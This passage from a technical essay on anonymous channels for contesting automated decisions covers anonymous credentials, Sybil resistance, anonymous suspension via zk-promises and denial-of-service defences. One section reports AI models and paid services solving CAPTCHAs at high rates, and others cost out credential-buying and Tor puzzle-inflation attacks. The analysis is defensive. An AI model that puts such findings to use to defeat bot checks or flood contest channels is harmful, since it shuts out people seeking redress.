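Quantum computers could still forge blind RSA tokens and ACT credits. That damage would be temporary, because a channel could move to a new scheme and reject old tokens. But if an attacker learned who had filed which contests, the channel couldn't undo it. Patton therefore argues that anything new should protect privacy against quantum computers from the start, even if protection against forgery comes later. Specialists in digital credentials call this "everlasting privacy", the main topic of the W3C's *CCG Atlantic Weekly 2025-10-28* (2025).

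### What could replace it

Patton also presented a repair for ARC that Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù had worked out. It works like the straight line in rate-limiting nullifiers, where one point reveals nothing about the secret. The phone commits to a random polynomial curve of degree *N*, and each tag is the curve's height at a position that depends on the label and the counter. Up to *N* tags reveal nothing that would link them, however powerful the attacker's computer is.

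The computing work for this repair grows in proportion to *N*, which covers all labels together. That would be too slow for a website that wanted to allow thousands of visits, but someone who files three contests a year for ten years needs an *N* of only 30. The extra work may therefore matter little for contests. However, the repair had no complete security analysis, and a channel that adopted it could no longer rely on a standard.

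ACT is further along in some ways. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring it for limiting requests from AI agents. But the February 2026 version of Schlesinger and Katz's specification was an individual draft without a working group's backing, and was due to expire that August.

A contest channel may not need either. Each January, the post office could sign three blinded numbers for Marta, giving her three one-use tokens, and record that she had received them. *Batched Token Issuance Protocol* (Robert, Wood and Meunier, 2026) specifies how a device can request several tokens at once. With blind RSA, the ombudsman can check the tokens using the post office's public key, so the two organisations don't need to share a secret. Marta's phone doesn't have to keep a counter, and even a future quantum computer couldn't link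 the tokens.

This requires the post office to sign more numbers than ARC does. If Marta needed three tokens for each of 40 separate channels, her phone would store 120 tokens, which take up about 42 kilobytes. As with decision receipts, phones should collect the tokens automatically, so that asking for them reveals nothing.

### One credential per person

All these methods limit contests per credential. They limit contests per person only if nobody can get two credentials, so the defence against Sybil attacks depends on enrolment. The post office and every other office that enrols people must recognise Marta if she tries to enrol again under another name.

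A *personhood credential* certifies that its holder is a unique human. *ZK-AMS* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such credentials to give each person one anonymous account on a blockchain. The person proves in zero knowledge that the credential is valid, and the system publishes a hash of the credential, a kind of fingerprint, to block a second registration. The person then opens an account using a *ring signature*, which shows that a member of a group signed without revealing which one.

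The organisation that issued the credential could presumably compute the same hash and see who had registered, though not which account each person held. Registration may reveal little about someone on a general platform, but in a contest channel it would show that they were preparing to complain. A nullifier made from a secret that the issuer doesn't know would therefore be safer.

A personhood credential also doesn't prove standing. With decision receipts, Marta's agency can receive at most 200,000 contests a year. In a country with ten million adults, a limit of three contests per person would allow 30 million. An ombudsman should still ask for a receipt from anyone who could have one, and keep the personhood credential for people like the warehouse applicants.

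Some people can't pass the identity check. A refugee may be waiting for papers, and a homeless person may have lost theirs. Others are disputing their identity itself, for example because the software confused them with someone who has the same name. These people may depend on the decision more than most.

Shelters, doctors or legal aid offices could vouch for people by issuing credentials, but someone who collected credentials from five unconnected organisations could file 15 contests instead of three. The organisations could compare lists to prevent this, but that would create a database of people who use shelters. Comparing fingerprints or faces would catch more duplicates but create a more dangerous database.

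It may be better to accept some duplicates and limit how many there can be. A shelter could write up to 200 letters a year that the post office would accept in place of an identity card. Even if every letter were false, they would add at most 600 contests. The post office would sign the same statement for everyone, so the credential wouldn't show that its holder came from a shelter. If shelters signed statements themselves, the phone's proof could hide which organisation had signed, as Rescorla and Barnes suggest for organisations with equally strict checks.

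Browser makers are working on a way to vouch for people without requiring documents. On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft. A website that already knows a user would issue anonymous tokens that the user's browser could present to other sites (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). A library account or an old email account could then help Marta show that she isn't a bot.

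PACT probably wouldn't enforce a limit per person, because someone with accounts at ten websites might collect tokens from all ten. It also has a different purpose. Schlesinger (2026), reporting on a May workshop, describes the top priority as sparing users repeated checks on different sites.

rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) warns that people will farm these tokens and that websites will respond by demanding proof of approved hardware. Google proposed a check of this kind but abandoned it in 2023. Under that proposal, according to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), device makers would have decided which systems counted as trustworthy, and websites could have shut out any browser they chose. A contest channel that required approved hardware might turn away people with old or unusual phones.

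### Buying credentials

Even a perfect identity check doesn't stop people from selling their credentials. Suppose an attacker wants to file 50,000 fabricated contests and each credential allows three. The attacker would need about 16,700 credentials, which would cost about $83,000 at an assumed price of $5 each. Reviewing the contests at 1.5 hours each would take 75,000 hours, a year's work for 50 reviewers. The attacker would therefore pay about $1.10 per hour of review time used up.

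The limit on each credential has a large effect on the cost:

| Contests per credential | Credentials needed for 50,000 contests | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | $250,000 |
| 3 | 16,667 | $83,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | $25,000 |
| 120 (three against each of 40 employers) | 417 | $2,100 |

As the last row shows, putting the employer's name in the label is risky. It lets each person contest three decisions by every employer, which seems fair, but a few hundred credentials could overwhelm the reviewers if the same ones handle all the contests. A single yearly limit across all employers is safer, with an exception for people who can show receipts for more decisions.

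An attacker may also need far fewer than 50,000 contests. Marta's agency has spare capacity for 2,000 contests a year, and an attacker could use that up with 667 credentials at three contests each. Those credentials would cost about $3,300.

The $5 price is a guess, and the real one would depend on what the seller gives up. Most people never contest a decision, so they would lose little by selling a credential that has no other use. They would probably want far more for one that also gave access to their bank account. But if people needed the same credential for everything, anyone who lost it or couldn't get one would be shut out of much more than the contest channel.

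The price might also rise as willing sellers ran out. Any seller could report the scheme, so it would be hard to recruit 16,700 of them quietly.

Technical measures can make selling less convenient. If a chip in Marta's phone holds the secret and never releases it, she can't send a buyer a copy. But her phone can still produce the proof for a contest that the buyer has written. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that people who work together can get round the limits.

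ACT could even make the trade easier. The holder can spend zero credits to get a new token with the same balance, which Schlesinger and Katz recommend for passing a token safely to someone else. Once the buyer has done this, the seller can't use the old token. Someone who buys an ARC credential has to trust the seller not to use up the counter first.

Expiry dates prevent attackers from stockpiling credentials over several years, but all three contests can still arrive in the same week. The ombudsman could instead allow one contest every four months. The yearly total would stay the same, but an attacker who wanted to file 50,000 contests at once would need 50,000 credentials and $250,000. The rule would also affect an honest person who received two wrong refusals in the same month. To keep that person from missing a deadline, the ombudsman could accept the second contest on time and start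 reviewing it when the next period began.

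## Suspending repeat abusers without unmasking them

A limit of three contests a year slows down someone who invents cases, but they can file three more every January. If the ombudsman running the channel knew who its users were, he or she could suspend that person. On an anonymous channel, the ombudsman may not discover that a contest was invented until three months after the sender logged out, and has no account to close.

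### What the law lets a channel refuse

Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It covers Articles 15 to 22, so it applies to contests under Article 22 as well as requests for a copy of one's data. Marta's benefits case would probably fall under national rules instead. Regulators read the exception narrowly. According to Mondaq's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*, they expect the organisation to prove that a request is unreasonable, not just burdensome or large. An organisation therefore can't refuse one person's contest because 20,000 others arrived in the same week.

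The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on abusive access requests on 19 March 2026. A man in Austria had subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, an optician in Germany, and thirteen days later asked for a copy of his data. The company refused, citing reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a press release, explains that even a first request can be excessive, but the company has to prove that he made it to create a claim for compensation, not to find out how the company used his data. The German court that referred the case still has to decide whether that was his purpose.

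The number of requests doesn't by itself determine whether the exception applies. According to the CJEU's *Monthly case law digest March 2026* (2026), an organisation may rely on it only in exceptional cases, after considering all the circumstances. The commentary *C-526/24 Brillen Rottler* (2026) points out that a public record of similar claims against other companies counts only if other evidence supports it. Refusing is also risky under the judgment, because someone whose request an organisation wrongly refuses can claim compensation for any damage they prove.

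Much of this evidence comes from a person's history. An ombudsman who receives an anonymous contest can't see what else the sender has filed, so they would have to prove abuse from that contest alone.

As part of planned changes to EU data protection rules, the European Commission has proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. An opinion on the proposal, summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, recommends judging abuse by whether the requester had an abusive intention.

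Article 12(5) concerns individual requests, whereas Article 23 of the Digital Services Act concerns the people who make them. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), online platforms must stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. They must warn the person first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable period. In each case they have to weigh at least:

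- how many unfounded complaints the person submitted
- what share these made up of everything the person submitted
- how serious the misuse was
- what the person intended, if the platform can tell

The Act gives more protection to "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority, than to ordinary users. If a trusted flagger sends many poor reports, the platform must inform a national authority, which investigates and hears the organisation before revoking its status. When an ordinary user complains too often, the platform decides whether to suspend them, even though the complaints are about its own decisions.

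### Losing a contest is not abuse

Most of the 7,000 contests that fail at Marta's agency each year may be honest. If the agency suspended everyone who lost three times in a row, an honest person with a 30 per cent chance of winning each contest would have a 34 per cent chance of losing their first three and being suspended (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

Similarly, under the Digital Services Act, a user who loses a dispute before an outside settlement body doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless the body finds that the user "manifestly acted in bad faith".

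For a contest channel, abuse could mean knowingly inventing facts, using another person's details without permission, or repeatedly resending, with nothing new, a contest that a reviewer has already decided. It wouldn't include making a weak argument, citing a legal reference that a language model invented if the sender believed it, or sending a contest that closely resembles 800 others.

Even with this definition, a single reviewer would accuse too many honest people. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 contests are fabricated, and a reviewer recognises 80 per cent of them but also wrongly labels 1 per cent of the honest ones as fabricated. The reviewer would make 160 correct accusations and 98 false ones, so 38 per cent of the people accused would be innocent.

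If a second reviewer with the same error rates had to agree, about 128 correct findings and one false finding would remain. This would take another 387 hours, about 2 per cent of the agency's capacity. The real improvement would be smaller, because both reviewers read the same file and an odd-looking payslip could mislead them both.

Neither reviewer should work for the agency, because the agency saves money whenever someone loses the ability to contest. The ombudsman could supply the first reviewer and an outside panel the second. Both should have to write down which fact was invented and how they know.

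### Linking users and checking blocklists

*Nymble*, a system from 2007, lets websites block individual users of Tor. It relies on two trusted parties. The first sees the user's internet address and issues a pseudonym. The second uses the pseudonym to produce a series of tickets for a set period, such as a day, without learning the address. If a user vandalises a page, the website sends that user's ticket to the second party and gets back a value that lets it recognise the user's later tickets that day. The user's earlier visits stay unlinked. However, the two parties could identify every user by combining their records.

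*BLAC* doesn't need a party with this power. For each submission, the user's device computes a new ticket from its secret, and the operator blocks someone by putting one of their tickets on a list. With every later submission, the device proves in zero knowledge that none of the listed tickets came from its secret.

The disadvantage, as *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains, is that the device must go through the entire list every time. If each entry took a thousandth of a second, a list of 1.5 million would take 25 minutes. *SNARKBlock*, a successor from 2022, greatly reduces the server's work, but the user's work still grows with the list.

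Another successor, *PEREA*, has the device check only its own last few tickets. This number is the same for every user, so the operator has to judge each submission before the user has sent that many more. On a busy website, this means either strict limits on users or frequent pauses while moderators catch up.

This computing time matters less for contests than for a forum. With 128 findings of abuse a year, the BLAC calculation would take about an eighth of a second. An ombudsman could end a suspension by deleting the ticket from the list. Some later schemes can add up several findings, which would allow a warning before a suspension. It is harder to make these schemes account for how many honest contests the same person has filed, which Article 23 requires platforms to consider.

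### How zk-promises works

Shih and colleagues designed zk-promises so that a service can apply rules like these to people it can't identify. The rules can be any program that works on a record stored on the user's device. In a contest channel, it would work like this:

1. **Creating the record.** When Marta enrols, her phone creates a record that contains her warnings, the end date of any suspension, a list of open tickets, the time of her last full check and a random serial number. The ombudsman's server stores only a commitment to the record.
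2. **Sending a contest.** Her phone makes a new version of the record with a fresh ticket on the list, and sends the ticket with her contest. It also reveals the old version's serial number and proves in zero knowledge that the old version was genuine, that it allowed her to contest, and that the phone changed it correctly.
3. **Imposing a penalty.** If the reviewers later find abuse, the ombudsman posts the ticket on a public board together with an encrypted penalty, without knowing whose ticket it is.
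4. **Checking the board.** Her phone compares each open ticket with the board. If the ticket is there, the phone has to apply the penalty to the record. Otherwise it proves that the ticket is absent.
5. **Contesting again.** Before the server accepts another contest, her phone proves that it has recently completed a full check and that the record shows no current suspension.

The ticket is a *callback*, an instruction that someone hands over now and the recipient can trigger later. Marta's phone can't leave a ticket off the list, because the proof in step 2 shows that it added one. It also can't reuse a version of the record from before a penalty, because the server rejects any serial number it has already seen.

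The phone proves that a ticket is absent by using the gaps between the tickets on the board. Suppose ticket numbers run from 1 to 100 and the board shows 20, 50 and 90. The server signs the gaps 1–19, 21–49, 51–89 and 91–100. A phone with ticket 37 proves that its ticket lies in one of the signed gaps, without revealing the ticket or the gap. The server has to sign the gaps again whenever the board changes, so an ombudsman might update the board once a week.

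Only the ombudsman can post a penalty for Marta's contest, because the ticket is also a public key derived from the ombudsman's key, and the board accepts only penalties with a matching signature. If the ombudsman's key were split between the ombudsman and the outside panel, neither could penalise anyone alone, though the cryptography still couldn't verify that a penalty was deserved.

### Times, sizes and limits

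Shih and colleagues tested two versions. In one, a central server signs the entries on the board. Users trust the server to keep the board accurate, but they don't rely on it to protect their anonymity. In the other, the entries form a hash tree, which lets anyone verify the board. The times for the tree version depend on how many entries the tree can hold.

| Task for the user's device | Central server | Hash tree |
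|---|---|---|
| Prove that the record allows a submission | 0.34 seconds | 0.32–0.56 seconds |
| Check one ticket | 0.57 seconds | 0.54–0.97 seconds |
| Do both in one proof | 0.91 seconds | 0.72–1.12 seconds |

The server takes 2.8 milliseconds to verify a proof, whatever the size of the board. In a test it handled 268 requests a second, whereas Wikipedia receives about 18 edits a second across all languages. A combined check and submission takes up about 750 bytes. A board with 65,536 record versions and as many penalties would take up about 23 megabytes, including all its signatures.

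These times come from a desktop computer with eight processor cores. If a phone took ten times as long, it would need about 20 seconds to check three open tickets and prove that it may send another contest. This is probably acceptable for something people do a few times a year.

The measurements don't cover several other risks:

- **A false board.** A dishonest server could show Marta's phone a different board from everyone else's and block all other users, so that whoever got through had to be Marta. As with the key directories for receipts, phones have to compare what they receive.
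- **A seized phone.** Until a ticket expires, the phone has to remember which contest it belongs to, so someone who takes the phone can connect Marta to her contests. Shih and colleagues warn that this may rule out the method for extremely sensitive uses. In their Wikipedia example tickets last 24 hours, but contests would need tickets that last for months. The phone also holds the key to Marta's mailbox, which would reveal much the same thing.
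- **The setup.** The proof method in the prototype requires someone to generate the system's parameters using secret random values and then destroy those values. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs and escape every penalty. Several organisations can generate the parameters together, so that forgery is possible only if all of them cheat.

### Staying away or losing the record

Someone who expects a penalty can stop checking the board, but then they can't contest decisions. Waiting for the ticket to expire doesn't help, because a penalty posted before the expiry date still counts when their phone next checks the board.

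Penalties should end on a fixed date, whether or not the user opens the app. If a six-month suspension began only when the phone detected it, someone who didn't open the app until they needed to contest a wrong refusal would then have to wait six months to do so.

In Shih and colleagues' examples, records also expire after a year without an update, so that the server doesn't have to store old versions forever. This would lock out honest people who contest a decision once every three years, unless the app refreshed their records in the background.

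A lost record causes more trouble, because nobody knows which one it is and so the ombudsman can't cancel it. If the ombudsman replaced lost records, anyone could falsely report a loss to get a second record, and a suspended person could do so to get a clean one. To prevent this, all records could last for a fixed two years, with no early replacements. Everyone would then get a clean record, which could cut a few suspensions short.

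Marta's phone could save an encrypted copy of the record after each change, so she could continue on a new phone. An older copy would be useless because the server would already have received its serial number. Without a current copy, she would have to contest decisions under her own name until the two years were over.

### A suspension that ends

A contest channel could respond to a first finding of abuse with a warning that lapses after a year, and to a second finding within that year with a six-month suspension. If someone sends two fabricated contests, the reviewers need three months for each, and the sender then has two months to reply before the ombudsman posts the ticket.

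| Date | What happens | The record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The fabricator sends an invented contest with ticket 37 | No warnings |
| 10 June | The ombudsman posts ticket 37 | No change yet |
| 20 June | The phone applies the penalty, and the fabricator sends another invented contest with ticket 81 | One warning |
| 20 November | The ombudsman posts ticket 81 | No change yet |
| 1 December | The phone applies the second penalty and can no longer produce the proof for a new contest | Suspended until 20 May |
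| 21 May | The phone proves that any suspension is over | Free to contest |

The ombudsman posts the same message, "abuse found", both times and never learns whether it led to a warning or a suspension. After 20 May, the phone proves only that no suspension is in force, so the ombudsman can't tell the fabricator from someone who was never suspended.

The record could also count all of a person's contests, so that two findings among 40 honest contests filed for relatives would have a milder effect than two out of two. Reviewers would judge the seriousness and intention of each contest, and the phone would calculate the number of findings and their share of all contests. However, the ombudsman couldn't count suspensions. Platforms have to publish that number, but an anonymous channel could publish only how many findings it made and how many it later reversed.

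Suspensions are more useful against people who keep coming back. They would do little against someone who buys thousands of credentials and uses them all in January, because the contests would already be in the queue by the time the first finding appeared in June.

A suspension should also take away only the anonymous channel, not the right to contest. Past abuse doesn't prove that the next contest is unfounded, and under Article 12(5) an organisation would have to show that each request it refused was unfounded. A suspended person who receives a real refusal should be able to contest it under their own name, with the usual deadline.

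### Notice and a way to contest the penalty

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking the rules, but only if they know the user's electronic contact details. A channel that copied this condition would not have to explain a suspension to an anonymous user.

The anonymous mailbox that delivers the answer to a contest can also deliver the notice. Before posting the ticket, the ombudsman would send the proposed finding, the claim the reviewers believe was invented, their evidence and the deadline for a reply. If Marta's bank had issued a strange-looking statement, she could explain it or send a better document. The key on her phone would prove that the reply came from the same person as the contest.

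A reviewer who had no part in the finding should decide on the accused person's reply. If no reply comes, the same reviewer should still check the evidence, because the person may not have opened the mailbox and silence shouldn't count as an admission. Three months for the first review, two for the reply and two for the final decision add up to seven, so a ticket that expires after nine months would leave two months to spare.

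Some people will see the notice only after the penalty has taken effect, perhaps when they try to contest another refusal, and they need a way to reverse it. In Shih and colleagues' Wikipedia example, each edit comes with two callbacks, one that changes the user's reputation and one that bans the user. A contest could similarly carry one ticket for imposing a penalty and another for cancelling it. If Marta won after the penalty took effect, the ombudsman would post the second ticket and her phone would remove the warning or suspension at its next check. The second ticket would need to last longer than the first, perhaps two years.

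The channel must always accept a reply to an accusation, even from someone it has suspended. Otherwise, a person suspended by mistake could not get the suspension corrected. The mailbox makes this easy because anyone with the key can open it, even while suspended.

### Revealing a name with several keys

Some designs go further and let a group of keyholders reveal a user's identity. Marta's phone would attach her encrypted name to each contest, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the name is hers. Five keyholders, such as a judge, the ombudsman, a data protection authority, a bar association and a charity, would each hold a share of the decryption key, and any three could decrypt the name together.

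The method replaces the straight line used in rate-limiting nullifiers with a parabola, which takes three points to determine instead of two. The secret key is the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder has one point on the curve. Two keyholders can learn nothing about the key from their points, but three can work it out. In practice, three keyholders can combine their points to decrypt one name without ever assembling the key.

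There are serious arguments for a power to reveal names. A contest might contain a credible threat against a reviewer, and suspending the sender wouldn't protect anyone. Someone might write that they intend to kill themselves, and the reviewer would want to send help that night. Somebody might forge documents in hundreds of other people's names. Knowing that three independent bodies could reveal a name might also deter some of this.

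Splitting the key protects against individual dishonesty. If each of the five keyholders had an independent 5 per cent chance of misusing or losing its share, the chance of at least three doing so would be about 1 in 860. But the risks aren't independent. One new law or court order could compel all five at once, especially if they are in the same country, and Marta's dispute is with part of that country's government.

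The power to reveal names also changes what the channel stores. With decision receipts and zk-promises, the ombudsman has no name to reveal. The alternative stores an encrypted name with every contest, including the thousands that nobody suspects of being abusive. An intruder could copy the file and wait for the keys to leak or, if the channel uses one of today's common encryption methods, for a quantum computer that can break it.

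Unmasking may well reveal the wrong person's name. If an attacker buys credentials for a large attack, the names attached to them belong to the people who sold them for a few dollars. Someone who fabricates a claim to get money has to give a name to the payment desk anyway.

For a benefits channel, the arguments against seem stronger. Reviewers can answer a desperate message through the mailbox, and the form can let people leave an emergency contact. The police can investigate a threat as they would an anonymous letter, though they are less likely to find the sender than if the ombudsman had a name.

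If a legislature insisted on the power anyway, it could limit the damage by allowing its use only for threats to life, putting keyholders in different countries and requiring them to publish how often they used it. The ombudsman should delete the encrypted name when a contest closes, and tell the person afterwards if anyone has read it. These safeguards would not protect Marta if someone had already copied the file.

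## Keeping the servers reachable during a traffic flood

Receipts, yearly limits and suspensions only work on contests that reach the ombudsman's server. An attacker can still block Marta's contest with a *denial-of-service attack*, which keeps the server so busy that her phone can't connect.

A traffic flood can consist of meaningless data, but the attacker may have to send thousands of requests a second and keep sending them. Attacking the reviewers instead can take only a few dozen fabricated contests a week, though these have to look plausible enough to occupy a reviewer. Fabricated contests also stay in the queue for months, whereas a server usually recovers quickly once the traffic stops.

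### What an open form exposes

A server can hold only a limited number of connections at once, so an attacker can use them up by opening thousands and sending nothing through them. The server can drop idle connections after a few seconds, but too short a timeout also cuts off people on slow mobile networks.

Attackers can fill a server's storage with attachments. If the form accepts 20-megabyte files from anyone, 50,000 uploads fill a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. They can also send a small compressed file that expands enormously when the server opens it. The Tor Project's *Security Release* (2026) fixed a flaw that let attackers bypass Tor's check for such files.

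An attacker can overload a server's processor by sending it invalid cryptographic proofs. Filling a request with random bytes takes almost no work, but the server has to do a calculation to find out that the proof is invalid. The zk-promises server handled 268 requests a second in its test, at about 750 bytes each. Sending that many takes only 1.6 megabits a second, less than most home connections provide.

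### Checks from cheapest to dearest

The server can limit the damage by doing the cheapest checks first and stopping at the first failure:

1. Does the request have the right size and format?
2. Does it name a current key, and is its serial number absent from the list of used ones?
3. If the server is overloaded, does the request include a solved puzzle?
4. Does the receipt carry a valid signature?
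5. Are any zero-knowledge proofs valid?
6. Are the attachments small enough and free of malicious code?

The server accepts attachments only after the first five checks, and a contest goes to the intake desk only after all six.

If 10,000 junk requests arrived each second, checking a zero-knowledge proof for each one, at 2.8 milliseconds per proof, would keep about 28 processor cores busy. Checking an RSA signature takes perhaps 0.03 milliseconds, so a server that checked signatures first would need less than a third of one core for that step. A signed decision receipt is a good early check because the attacker can't forge the signature. *Onion Pass*, by Döpmann, Franck and Tschorsch, proposes tokens for a similar purpose on websites inside the Tor network.

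Someone with one genuine receipt could still send it repeatedly with invalid proofs, so the server should allow only a few failures per receipt each hour. It should also mark the receipt as used only after the whole contest has arrived. Otherwise a dropped connection could use up Marta's only contest.

Someone contesting a decision could first send a message of about a kilobyte, containing only the receipt and the reason for refusal. That would establish the date of the contest, and they could upload their evidence when the server was less busy. The mailbox for answers should run on a separate machine, so that an attack on the form doesn't stop people from reading decisions they may want to appeal.

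### Blocking network addresses

Many websites count the requests from each internet address and block the busiest addresses. Like the cap that the credit bureaus' trade association wanted, this can shut out people who file from libraries and shelters. It can also block mobile customers, because operators often put many of them behind a single address. With a limit of 20 contests an hour per address, a charity with 800 clients would need 40 hours to file one contest for each.

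People who reach an ordinary website through Tor appear to come from the last relay on their path, so blocking that relay's address blocks everyone else using it. An *onion service*, a website that people can reach only through Tor, receives no visitor addresses. The Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ* gives this as the reason per-address limits can't protect such sites.

Attackers can rent *residential proxies*, which send their traffic through household connections. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 22 groups that try out stolen passwords in bulk. The groups combined these proxies with CAPTCHA-solving services in 65 per cent of the attacks.

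A short-term limit on requests from each address can still stop a crude attack from one machine. The server could keep the request counts in memory for ten minutes and never write them to disk. When an address goes over the limit, the server could require a solved puzzle instead of refusing the request.

### AI systems and CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that should be easy for people and hard for software, such as clicking on every picture that contains a bus. Software now passes many of them. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, ran free AI models on an ordinary laptop and got through 92.6 per cent of 500 real sessions of Google's reCAPTCHA. In an earlier test, the models solved only about half of the individual picture puzzles, but a session can include several. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates that a solver with slightly more than a 40 per cent chance per attempt succeeds within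 three attempts over 80 per cent of the time.

An attacker can also pay a service to solve the CAPTCHAs. Ousat and colleagues tested seven commercial solving services, which largely defeated the puzzle-based CAPTCHAs, with a success rate of 100 per cent. The services charge between 10 cents and $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs, so solving 50,000 would cost between $5 and $250.

General-purpose AI models vary more. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 per cent on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74 per cent and Qwen-Max 9 per cent. Success rates fell when the test also checked how a model clicked and dragged to reach the answer. Companies have since released stronger models, so these figures understate what attackers can do. Specialised training also raised one open model's success rate from 39.3 to 84.2 per cent in *CAPTCHA Solving for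 Native GUI Agents* (2026).

Some newer systems score the visitor's browser and behaviour instead of showing a puzzle. The solving services passed one of these, reCAPTCHA v3, only 23 per cent of the time on average. However, Ousat and colleagues found that the score depended heavily on whether the browser had an established Google account, and that AI agents passed once they had one. Such a check would be hardest on someone who had opened a fresh browser to protect her privacy. Google would also learn that she had visited the contest form.

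### How Tor's puzzles work

*Proof of work* requires the visitor's device to do a calculation before the server does any demanding work. Tor introduced it for onion services in August 2023. When a visitor asks to connect, an onion service has to build an encrypted path through several relays to a meeting point. According to the Tor Project's *Motivation*, this lets attackers create a disproportionate amount of work with requests that take little effort to send.

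The Tor Project's *Onion service proof-of-work* specifies the puzzle:

1. The service publishes a random number called a seed, which it replaces roughly every two hours, and a suggested *effort*.
2. The visitor's software chooses an effort *E* and combines it with the seed, the service's identity and a number of its own.
3. It feeds the result into a function called Equi-X, which takes a fairly constant amount of computing to solve.
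4. It hashes the solution and all the inputs into a number *R* between 0 and 4,294,967,295. If *R* × *E* is no larger than 4,294,967,295, it has solved the puzzle. Otherwise it changes its own number and tries again.

At an effort of 100, *R* must be at most 42,949,672, which happens about once in 100 tries. At an effort of 200, it happens about once in 200 tries, so doubling the effort doubles the average work. A visitor who happens to get a low *R* can't then claim a higher effort, because *E* is one of the inputs.

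The service has to check only one solution. It first checks that the seed is recent and that nobody has used the solution before. Then it repeats the hash, and finally it verifies the Equi-X solution, which takes more computation.

In the Tor Project's *Common protocol*, requests that pass go into a queue. The service takes the request with the highest effort first, and the oldest one if several have the same effort. Requests without a solution count as zero effort, so they still get through when the service has time. If the queue overflows, Tor's current software throws away the half with the lowest effort. If a visitor's software gets no answer, it should double the effort and try again. Once the effort has reached 1,000, it should increase by a factor of 1.5 instead, up to a maximum of 10,000.

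The service adjusts the suggested effort every five minutes, starting from zero. If the queue is overloaded, the service divides the total effort of all requests that entered the queue by the number of requests it handled. The new suggestion is this figure or the old suggestion plus one, whichever is larger.

For example, suppose the suggested effort is 20 and 100,000 requests with that effort arrive in five minutes. At the default rate of 250 a second, the service handles 75,000 of them. The new suggested effort is (100,000 × 20) ÷ 75,000, or about 27. Once the queue is nearly empty, the suggested effort falls by a third at each update, to 18 and then 12.

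### Results since 2023

In *Onions Got Puzzled*, Lee, Kim and Kang (2025) used 30 processor cores to flood their own onion service on the live Tor network for 24 hours. Most test visits timed out at Tor Browser's 90-second limit when the puzzles were off, but turning them on kept the wait to only a few seconds longer than the usual ten or so.

But Lee and colleagues also found that an attacker could use the puzzles themselves to keep people out. A short, well-timed burst of requests pushed the suggested effort above the maximum of 10,000, even though the service was not congested. The burst cost $1.20 in computing, and keeping the effort high cost about 10 cents an hour. A plain flood with the same effect would have cost about $479 an hour. While the effort was high, visits from a desktop computer took more than 30 seconds on average, and visits from two slower phones took more than 90.

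Lee and colleagues argue that no adjustment rule can fully resist both floods and this kind of inflation. Let *α* be the share of an update period in which the attacker sends requests, *β*(*α*) the next suggested effort divided by the effort the attacker used, and *γ* the maximum of this ratio. They define resistance to floods as the area under the curve of *β* from 0 to 1, and resistance to inflation as the area between the curve and *γ*. The two areas add up to *γ*, so a rule can increase one only by reducing the other.

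The proof follows almost directly from those definitions, but the problem is real in practice. An onion service can announce only one suggested effort for everyone, and the announcement spreads slowly through public directories. An ordinary website can change its puzzle within seconds, so a contest channel hosted on one could recover from a false alarm much faster.

Lee and colleagues proposed a rule that would raise the cost of inflation to about $383 an hour. *Updating the Proof-of-Work Control Loop* (Aptekar-Cassels, 2025) proposed another rule, under which the timing of a request within the five minutes would no longer matter. That proposal was still open in December 2025.

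The puzzles also take much longer on old devices. According to the Tor Project's FAQ, a puzzle with an effort of 10,000 takes about 40 seconds on a fast desktop computer and 115 seconds on a phone from 2018. On processors that can't run the faster version of the code, it can take 13 to 26 minutes. The FAQ also says that a crowd of honest visitors, such as readers of a popular news story, can overload a service even if they all solve puzzles. The same could happen to a contest channel the day after an agency sends out thousands of refusals.

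The defence has also created some risks. In June 2026 the Tor Project fixed a bug that could crash services using it. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* that the published effort reveals how busy a service is and can help a network operator locate it. Being located hardly matters to an ombudsman whose location is already public.

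Even so, SecureDrop's *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface* encourages all newsrooms to turn the puzzles on, and new installations have them on by default. It is hard to say how many attacks the puzzles have deterred because, as the FAQ notes, attacks that didn't happen are hard to measure.

### What a puzzle costs an attacker

pavel (2023), in *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services*, the official announcement, describes a solved puzzle as proof that a user is "genuine and not a bot". But a bot can solve the puzzle as well as Marta's phone can. The FAQ is more accurate in saying that the method verifies effort, not users.

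In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed using proof of work against junk email, with senders doing a calculation for each message. Laurie and Clayton (2004) examined how much computing power spammers had and found that the idea wouldn't work. As CircleID summarises the argument, spammers used hijacked computers, so a puzzle hard enough to deter them would also have stopped many honest people from sending their mail. *Re* (2004), a message from the mailing-list debate about the paper, considers a 60-second puzzle, which would have limited each computer to 1,440 emails a day and raised the price of spam to only about 0.1 cents per email. Laurie (2004) concluded more cautiously in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* that proof of work "cannot be a complete solution in itself".

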